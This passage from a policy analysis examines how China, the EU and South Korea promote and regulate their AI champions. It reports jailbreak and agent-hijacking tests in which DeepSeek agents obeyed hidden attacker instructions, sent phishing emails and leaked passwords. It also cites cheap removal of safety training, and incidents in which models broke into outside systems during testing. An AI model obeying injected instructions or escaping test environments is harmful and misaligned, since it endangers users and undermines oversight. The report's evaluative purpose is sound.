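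Zhang also warns that a government with a stake in an AI developer has a conflict of interest and "may think twice before intervening aggressively", including on safety. She is discussing proposals for the US government to buy shares in AI companies, and does not apply the point to China. Yet coordinating an ecosystem could make the conflict worse. If the national AI fund lost its whole investment in DeepSeek, it would lose about 2 billion yuan, or 3% of its starting capital, which is a small loss to accept for stopping a dangerous model. But if many Chinese firms had built their products on DeepSeek's models and bought Huawei chips to run them, stopping those models would hurt all of these firms, and officials would have to consider those losses even if the state owned no shares.

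A platform's owner also has reasons to be strict. Apple removes harmful apps partly because a scandal over one would damage its whole store. China's government could similarly restrain DeepSeek to protect the reputation of Chinese AI abroad. This incentive seems strongest for failures the public can see, such as Baidu's stalled taxis, and much weaker for a dangerous ability that only the developer has noticed.

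### Chips and passports

The government was steering DeepSeek before it owned any of the company. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company, after R1's success, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. These problems helped delay the model by months.

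Officials apparently slowed the release of a leading Chinese model by pressuring the company, without owning shares in it or publishing an order. The state could presumably use the same kind of pressure to delay a release for more safety testing, but here it aimed to reduce dependence on American chips.

Controls on staff had a similar aim, to stop knowledge from leaving China. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and could not travel abroad freely, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. High-Flyer reportedly held the passports, so it is unclear how much of this was a government order and how much was the company protecting its secrets.

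There is no public sign that officials have used their influence over DeepSeek to make it test a model for dangerous capabilities, delay a release on safety grounds or report an incident, though they may have done so privately. DeepSeek has filed its chatbot models under the ordinary rules and signed the voluntary commitments of December 2024, but many firms without state shareholders did the same. The one clear advance in its safety reporting came when reviewers for *Nature* asked for more information and DeepSeek added details about safety to its paper on R1, which the journal published in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without its filters as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with them running.

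### What outside testers found

Cisco, an American network equipment company, tested R1 within two weeks of its release. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used an automated method to rephrase them until the model complied. R1 complied with all 50. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, but 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model with downloadable weights. The sample is small, but 50 out of 50 still suggests a true rate above roughly 94% for R1. Because Llama did almost as badly, it is hard to blame R1's weakness on DeepSeek's nationality or its ties to the state.

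The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a broader study in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Two of the safety tests matter most here:

- In the jailbreak test, CAISI sent overtly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, against 8% for the American models.
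- In the hijacking test, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment, where they came across hidden instructions from an attacker. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. Chinese rules encourage this, because answers that damage the national image fail the filing test. The same behaviour can therefore help a model do well on the Chinese test and count against it in CAISI's evaluation.

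CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Trump administration had directed it in the AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models for political bias. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the study on its release to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI also ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, without the safety filters in DeepSeek's own service. This may explain some of the gap, although gpt-oss is also downloadable.

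Even so, the basic finding is credible. Cisco had found the same weakness eight months earlier with a different method, although it has its own interest because it sells AI security products. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the models and repeat the tests. The exact ratios are less reliable because they depend on which attacks and which American models CAISI chose, and they do not apply to the later V4.

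These studies mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how much harm it could do if it complied. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory examined that potential harm in a risk analysis of Chinese and American models, including DeepSeek's. The analysis covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed the lines the laboratory considered intolerable, but could not rule out that most had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory develops models itself and has no power to stop a release, but its work shows that China has people who could run such tests for a regulator.

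### Why a regulator cannot recall downloaded weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, the trained parameters needed to run them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines without contacting DeepSeek. This helps regulators get information, because CAISI could test the models without the company's permission. But it removes most of regulators' power to withdraw a model later.

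In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order did not affect people running R1 on their own computers. The Chinese government has far more power over DeepSeek and could close its service, make it delete its files and arrest its managers, but it too would have difficulty controlling copies in other countries.

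DeepSeek can't repair those copies either. If it discovers that a model gives useful help with a weapon, it can update its own service within hours, but everybody else must choose to install the new version. People who want the dangerous answers will keep the old one, and they can also remove its refusals. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. The cost would be higher for a model as large as DeepSeek's, but probably still small for a criminal group.

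Suppose testers discover a serious danger three months after a model's release, and the model would otherwise remain useful for two years. Withdrawing a hosted model limits the exposure to three months, but if the weights can be downloaded, the exposure can last the full two years. The regulator in Carpenter's model waits partly because approval is hard to reverse. By the same logic, officials should test an open model for longer than a closed one of the same ability.

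China's rules do not clearly require this. The Interim Measures exempt development, so it is unclear whether a company that only published weights would need to file anything. DeepSeek must file because it also runs a chatbot, but the assessment covers the model's answers, not what a stranger could make it do after retraining.

A regulator would keep some control after a model's release, because the largest models need servers that few individuals can afford. Most people use them through a cloud company, and a government could order cloud companies in its own country to stop offering a model. Such an order would help protect ordinary users, but it would do less to stop a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group, which could buy or rent servers elsewhere.

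Officials could avoid the problem by forbidding DeepSeek to publish a model's weights until the model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Liang would probably resist, because people close to him describe him as firmly committed to open-source AI, according to 陈. The rule would also conflict with the policy that Zhang describes, since Chinese chips gain customers when more developers around the world download DeepSeek's models.

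## Mistral and the European Union's AI Act

While the European Union was still writing its main AI law, France and Germany each wanted to protect a domestic company from it. Mistral, founded in Paris in early 2023, builds large language models and lets anyone download many of them. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was then Germany's leading developer. Neither government formally designated its startup as a champion. France's public investment bank took a small part in Mistral's first funding round, but the political support that both governments gave their companies in Brussels mattered more in 2023.

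President Macron announced €1.5 billion of public money for French AI in 2018, the same again in 2021 and more than €1 billion in 2023. In June 2023 he told a Paris trade fair that he wanted France to have AI "champions". Much of the money paid for research institutes, training and supercomputers that many organisations could use. Mistral gained more directly from the government's attempts to weaken regulation, and von Thun calls it a key beneficiary of them.

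Cédric O connected Mistral to the French government. He was Macron's digital minister until 2022, and then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its major shareholders, according to Fortune. In September 2023 the government put him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on its advisory committee on generative AI. His lobbying of former colleagues was controversial, but it may have changed fewer minds than his critics assumed, since he had already called it "nonsense" to put regulation before innovation in 2021, when he was still a minister and Mistral did not exist.

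### The negotiation over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Its draft mostly regulated uses of AI, such as credit scoring, and barely covered the general models behind them. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for every developer of a foundation model, a large model that other companies adapt to many purposes. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, bring in independent experts, and register their models in an EU database.

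France, Germany and Italy answered with a joint paper in November. Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that the three governments wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. Companies could choose whether to sign, but the code would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that developers would also publish "model cards" explaining how each model works.

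The governments' main argument, quoted by TechInformed, was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". This is partly right, because the same model can draft emails or help to diagnose cancer, and the company selling the diagnostic tool knows far more about the patients than the model's developer does. But that company can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it would be legally responsible for faults it can't fix. The argument also fails for abilities that are dangerous without any further product. If a criminal uses a model directly to break into a hospital's network, there is no application developer for the law to regulate.

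The three countries could have blocked the Act with the support of one more state. They hold about 47% of the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules, a group of at least four states with more than 35% of the population can stop a law. Parliament and civil society groups still pushed back, and negotiators reached a deal in early December.

| | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
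|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | Models of companies that sign a code | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" |
| Documentation | Technical documents and a summary of copyrighted training material | Model cards | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Risk assessment | Every developer | Left to the code | Only for models with systemic risk |
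| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, from August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. In December 2023, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had exceeded that threshold.

### How much the champions changed

The champions and their governments lost on the main issue, because the Act imposes binding duties on developers and fines for breaking them. Macron warned afterwards that the EU would have to reevaluate the rules if they drove away "AI pioneers and leaders". France still voted for the Act in February 2024, as did every other member state.

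The three governments may have won a narrower duty to assess risks. Parliament's draft would have applied this duty to every model Mistral released, but the final Act applied it only to models above the threshold, which initially spared Mistral. Negotiators had been discussing heavier duties for the most powerful models before the three-country paper appeared, so the governments did not invent the idea, though they may have made it easier to accept. The Act's code of practice also looks like a concession to them, but a developer that refuses to sign it still has to comply with the law in some other way.

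It's also hard to separate the champions' influence from everybody else's. Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken had signed a letter in June 2023 warning that the Act would damage European competitiveness, and American technology companies were lobbying too. Von Thun cites reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied their governments heavily, so the two startups probably focused the governments' opposition on foundation models, but the French government already disliked strict AI rules before Mistral existed. The champions probably came close to removing the binding duties and had a modest effect on who bears the heaviest ones.

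Germany's interest in the question was short-lived. By January 2025, according to Fortune, the well-financed AI startups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. Aleph Alpha had switched from competing with the largest developers to helping companies and governments use AI. If Germany had got its way in 2023, Europe would have had a weaker law for every developer, including the American ones, partly to protect a company that soon stopped competing with them.

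### The Microsoft deal

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI* dates Microsoft and Mistral's announcement of a multi-year partnership to 26 February 2024. Microsoft invested €15 million and began selling Mistral's models through its cloud. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was "lobbying fiercely" to soften the Act.

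The Microsoft deal weakened the case that politicians had made for Mistral. They had defended lighter rules as a way to keep Europe from depending on American companies, but Mistral, the chief beneficiary, was arranging to reach its customers through one of the largest. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer, so it stood to gain from light rules whether or not Mistral succeeded. If legislators had known about the talks in November, some would probably have trusted the sovereignty argument less, but they learned of the deal only after they had settled the Act's text.

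The argument still had some merit after the deal. A startup needs customers, and Microsoft's stake was far too small to control the company. Mistral remained French, although Fortune reported that it also held talks with Meta and Apple about partnerships during 2024. By October 2026 it was training its largest model in its own European data centres and offering it on a service that it says it runs independently of other digital service providers, though the chips still come from Nvidia. A government that relaxes a safety rule for the sake of independence could reasonably ask the company for commitments about ownership and suppliers in return, but the reported terms of the three-country paper included none.

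### Which duties now bind Mistral

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Mistral has had to meet these requirements since August 2025, and they require it to disclose more than it has volunteered. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data, and quoted it as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

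The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with systemic risk, including notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting. Whether these duties bind Mistral depends largely on how much compute it uses for training. Mistral lists its December 2025 flagship, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. It trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At a typical efficiency, those chips would take a little over three months to reach the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, so the classification is right if training took less time than that. Mistral has not said how long training took, so outsiders cannot check.

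Its newest flagship, Large 4, is more likely to have crossed the line. Mistral says that it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts the training time at about two months. Each chip can perform roughly $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at a common training precision. Suppose the training run achieved 40% of that, or $10^{15}$. Multiplying the number of chips by 60 days, the 86,400 seconds in a day and the speed of each chip gives:

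$$3{,}800 \times 60 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{15} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is about twice the threshold, but at 20% efficiency the total would fall almost exactly on it. A second check uses the model's size. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of a word), and Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach $10^{25}$ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but Alibaba reported using slightly more, about 36 trillion tokens, for its Qwen3 models. Large 4 is probably above the threshold.

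A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can use. So Mistral could face the heavier duties for Large 4 even if the estimate above is too high.

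Mistral has also signed the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer of a systemic-risk model assesses its risks before putting it on the market and keeps monitoring them afterwards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies and questioned whether the compute threshold identified the right ones.

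The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that hosts a chatbot can search its own logs, but it may never find out about an incident involving a model that other people run on their own machines.

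LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) confirmed that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4 by 30 October. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that this exemption ends once a model reaches the systemic-risk level. Enforcing the Act is difficult because a recall order could not retrieve copies of Large 4, just as it could not retrieve copies of DeepSeek's models.

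Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Several leading closed models score close to zero because they refuse the task. Mistral argues that defenders need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a provider's refusal in the middle of an attack is a security risk. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, because attackers also need to reproduce vulnerabilities and many organisations take months to install a fix.

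Before releasing the weights, Mistral spent about three weeks testing the model with security companies, selected partners and "state authorities", who used a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. It is unclear whether the AI Office was among those authorities. If the authorities were mainly French, the French government, which promotes Mistral, may have learned more about the model's dangers than the AI Office, which regulates the company.

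### Calls for delay and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, a month before the first duties on models took effect, Mensch and dozens of other European executives signed an open letter asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code within weeks. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can dislike a law and still want a clear way to comply with it.

Mistral later set out its requests in a policy paper. It wants the EU to publish standards and guidelines before any new rule applies, to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models, and to accept compliance with one law as compliance with equivalent duties in another. It also proposes a single EU platform for reporting incidents under three cybersecurity and data laws, with a common deadline such as 72 hours. A single platform could improve safety, because a company filing several different reports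 during an emergency may file them all badly. Requiring guidelines before every rule applies is riskier, because anyone who delays the guidelines would also delay the rule.

The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The adopted version postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

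The delay did not apply to the rules on general-purpose models. During negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the package would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over developers. Mistral's customers gained time, but Mistral's own duties as a developer stayed on schedule. According to the European Commission, the changes also transfer oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office. That reduces the role of national authorities, including those in France, which a government trying to shelter its champion would want to avoid.

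### The AI Office's first four months

Developers' duties applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Mistral could probably survive a €15 million fine, but taking a model off the market would cost it much more.

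The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Mätzler does not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Mistral was one of them.

The Commission has directed its public pressure at American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Yicai reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict,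 withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating both companies by October, but it was doubtful whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, supports this doubt because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, which suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore all unreleased models. If the Act does not cover models that escape during testing, the EU would have much the same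 gap as China, whose rules exempt development, and Mistral would benefit as much as OpenAI.

These cases provide little evidence for or against favouritism. Mistral has disclosed no comparable break-in, so the Commission had less reason to pursue it. A fair comparison would need a European and an American developer that had failed in similar ways, and so far there is no such pair.

### A backer in Paris and a regulator in Brussels

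The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models across the EU, so France can lobby for Mistral but can't decide whether it has broken them. The Office holds no shares in Mistral, and French ministers can't give it orders. It also has a diplomatic reason to be even-handed. When the EU fined Google €890 million in July for breaking competition rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the AI Office punished OpenAI and excused Mistral for the same offence, it would give Washington strong evidence that the EU treats American companies unfairly.

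The separation is less complete inside the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to succeed. Its January 2024 support package made nearly €3 billion available for computing infrastructure, startups and industrial use of AI. Henna Virkkunen, who announced the start of enforcement, is the commissioner for "tech sovereignty", as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). She has political reasons both to regulate AI developers and to want a European one among the leaders. Her conflict is milder than a French minister's, because her success does not depend on one company in Paris. But Europe has so few large developers that promoting European AI often means promoting Mistral.

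Governments can also influence enforcement indirectly through the AI Office's staffing. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees, including 34 working on compliance and 38 on safety. McNeil described 38 additional people as already joining, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the extra posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is probably the better one, since it separates the existing safety team from the proposed recruits. Member states help set that budget, so a government that wanted lenient enforcement could oppose new posts on grounds of cost, without mentioning a company. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which estimated that the office would need at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

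A staff shortage would make the AI Office rely more on what developers choose to tell it. CEPS argues that the office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. That would be especially useful for Large 4, because much of what the regulator sees depends on the developer's own classification, compute figures and risk assessment. As a first step, the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

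The larger weakness is that France also helps make the law. In 2023 it tried to keep the binding duties out of the Act, and it votes on every amendment. The separation, which governments have tried for decades in nuclear power, protects individual decisions from French interference but not the rules those decisions apply. So far the rules on general-purpose models have survived the three-country paper, the call for a two-year pause and the Omnibus. Parliament had to agree to any change in the law, and the champions' opponents could fight there in public.

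The compute threshold may be easier to change, because the Commission can do so without a new law unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Raising it could be justified, since training runs grow every year and the Code's drafters doubted the number. But raising it to $10^{26}$, the level South Korea uses, would probably exempt Large 4 from the heavier duties unless the Commission designated it individually. France could support that change as a technical update.

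## South Korea: one ministry that selects the champions and regulates them

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chooses the country's AI champions and also enforces its main AI law. Mistral's supporters in Paris, by contrast, have to persuade a regulator in Brussels. The South Korean minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research, one of the chosen companies, until he joined the government in mid-2025.

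Below him, different officials present the two roles. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, announces the results of the contest between the champions. The ministry runs it with a promotion agency called NIPA (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*). Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, explained the AI Basic Act to reporters two days before it took effect on 22 January 2026 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

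The Act itself both promotes and regulates AI. Of the 46 articles in the official contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), 17 are in a chapter on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and only six (Articles 31 to 36) deal with companies' duties. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends leaving regulation to the ministries that know each industry, such as the health ministry for medical AI. That would take some oversight away from the ministry that promotes the champions, although ITIF recommends it because of the other ministries' expertise. For a general-purpose model, no other ministry is an obvious regulator.

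### A title that companies can lose

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams to build foundation models with Korean technology. The team leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; the telecom operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, an affiliate of the game developer NCSoft; and the startup Upstage. According to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* in The Korea Times, the teams were to share 200 billion won (about $140 million) of support, including advanced chips, datasets from the national archives and statistics office, and 20 billion won worth of broadcast video for training.

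The support also includes the title of "K-AI company", so the government formally designates these teams as well as giving them public resources. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) describes a programme, running until 2027, in which the ministry reviews the teams every six months and eliminates some of them. China's designated firms face no such contest, and even TAL apparently kept its title.

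The first review ended on 15 January 2026. LG scored 90.2 out of 100, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. The ministry eliminated NC AI and, more surprisingly, Naver Cloud.

Naver failed the ministry's test of independence, which required each team to start with untrained weights and train them itself. Naver's model handled video and sound through encoders, components that turn images or audio into numbers a language model can process. According to its technical report, the encoders came from an existing open model and Naver used their weights unchanged. The licence allowed this, and Ryu said at the briefing that using outside encoders was common. He objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen instead of training them further, according to the transcript published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*.

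Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this reply because the evaluation was already over, but it said it would make the standard more specific for later rounds. That suggests the original rule was not clear enough. Companies could reasonably have read "independent" in more than one way, though Naver had not asked in advance what the word meant.

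The ministry had planned to keep four teams and now had three, so it opened a new competition for the empty place. Any company could apply, and the two the ministry had just eliminated could do so without penalty. Naver declined to return. The startup Motif Technologies won the place, and critics accused the ministry of changing its rules midway.

### The second round

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif. The decision was controversial because Motif's model had by far the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used international measure of AI performance. The index scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). According to a column in ZDNet Korea, the ministry first withheld the teams' total scores, then published them without notice on 27 August.

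| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Contest total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The index counted for 25 of the contest's 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a four-point lead in the contest score. Ryu said Motif had fallen behind on how usable and widely applicable its model was. Motif filed an objection asking for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, but said it was not trying to get back into the contest. The ministry promised a decision within 15 days.

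The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. An official in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]* valued each team's share at about 40 billion won ($27 million), the cost of renting the chips for six months. The ministry had planned to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026 but has moved the decision to early 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

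### How much safety counted

Safety was a small part of the first review. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert judgement 35 and users' opinions 25. Ten of the benchmark points came from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. These tests covered mathematics, reasoning, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry gave no separate weight for safety, but if the five subjects counted equally, safety was worth two points out of 100.

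The weight of the agency's tests rose to 15 points in the second round, so safety would be worth three points if they were split equally. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, so even if LG had scored full marks on safety and Motif zero, that difference alone would not have decided which of them was eliminated.

The experts may also have considered safety. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). But LG came third, and the ministry has not said how many points those qualities earned. By contrast, practical use explicitly counted for 40 points, including the 25 for users' opinions and 15 within the expert assessment.

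The ministry eliminated any team that failed the independence test, whatever its other scores. It has announced no equivalent rule for safety, so a team could make up for a poor safety result with a higher mathematics score.

The timetable also discourages caution. A team that spent two months of a six-month round looking for dangerous capabilities would have a third less time to improve its model. The team might gain a point or two for safety but lose more on benchmarks and usability.

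### What the Act requires of powerful models

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of very powerful models. A model must meet three conditions at once, according to the lawyer Andrew Eichen, whose account Eichen based on the enforcement decree and the ministry's guidelines:

- its training used at least $10^{26}$ operations in total;
- it represents the state of the art;
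- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. It refers to the total number of operations used in a training run, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, although some English summaries wrongly give it in operations per second.

A developer that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. A group independent of the development and marketing teams must carry out the assessments and update them every quarter. The developer must report a serious incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, describe its first response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days. These deadlines are stricter than most in the EU's code of practice. But none of the duties Eichen lists requires the developer to get the ministry's approval before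 releasing a model.

Sources disagree about whether the final decree kept the safety provisions that the ministry had drafted. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the final text omits them. But Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry had said a month earlier that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and Eichen treats the threshold as part of the law. The threshold is therefore probably in force.

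The detailed duties are less settled. Eichen notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. In August 2026, seven months after the safety duty in Article 32 took effect, the ministry was still consulting on a formal notice about how developers should meet it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents the software industry, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the Act.

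The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry can impose it only on a developer that has ignored an order to correct a violation. The ministry has also promised not to investigate or punish companies for at least a year, and may extend this grace period. This is forbearance under the definition used for other countries, because the ministry could still issue corrective orders during the year, as Eichen points out. Foreign companies and eliminated contestants benefit equally, so the grace period does not favour the champions.

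Korean startups had asked for leniency. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 survey of 101 startups, 98% did not feel ready to comply. One legislator proposed delaying the Act until 2029, and the grace period was a compromise between that proposal and immediate enforcement. Lee thinks the maximum fine is too small to matter to medium-sized and large companies, and recommends raising it and phasing in penalties.

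### Whether the safety duties reach the champions

SK Telecom's first contest model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for each token. The company's technical report puts the training data at about 10 trillion tokens. The rule used above for Mistral's Large 4 gives a total of:

$$6 \times (33 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2 \times 10^{24}$$

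This is one-fiftieth of the Korean threshold and one-fifth of the EU's, so Korea could have adopted the EU threshold and still exempted A.X K1.

The newer A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). If the same share of them is active, each token uses about 44 billion. Training would then reach $10^{26}$ operations only after about 380 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

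The government's chips give a second way to check. A B200 can perform about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at a common training precision. Suppose a team achieves 40% of that, or $0.9 \times 10^{15}$, and runs all 1,000 chips without a break for six months, which is about $1.6 \times 10^{7}$ seconds:

$$1{,}000 \times (0.9 \times 10^{15}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}$$

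A team that used its whole allocation on a single training run would reach only a seventh of the threshold. SK Telecom and LG can add their own chips, but they would need about 6,000 more to cross the threshold in the same time.

The safety duties therefore almost certainly do not apply to any of the champions. In January 2026 the government said they applied to no model, Korean or foreign. That is surprising, because the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Officials may have doubted the estimate, or thought that Grok 4 did not meet one of the other two conditions.

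A smaller company could also come under Article 32 by substantially modifying another developer's powerful model, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters. This is the only way a developer with 1,000 chips might become subject to the safety duties, but the contest's independence rule prevents champions from using it by requiring them to train their own models from scratch.

Other parts of the Act do affect them. SK Telecom offers its model through a consumer assistant, and Upstage is putting its model into the web portal Daum. The providers of these services must therefore tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it generates. The Act also sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in fields such as energy, health care and lending, but in January the government said that no Korean service yet fell into that category.

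None of this proves that the ministry set the threshold to protect its champions. The ministry cited American practice as one reason, and the threshold also exempts nearly all foreign developers. The choice may matter more in future, because a training run of $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Korean one. ITIF argues that compute predicts risk poorly, and would abandon compute thresholds and have the country's AI Safety Institute test models already in use.

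### The AI Safety Institute

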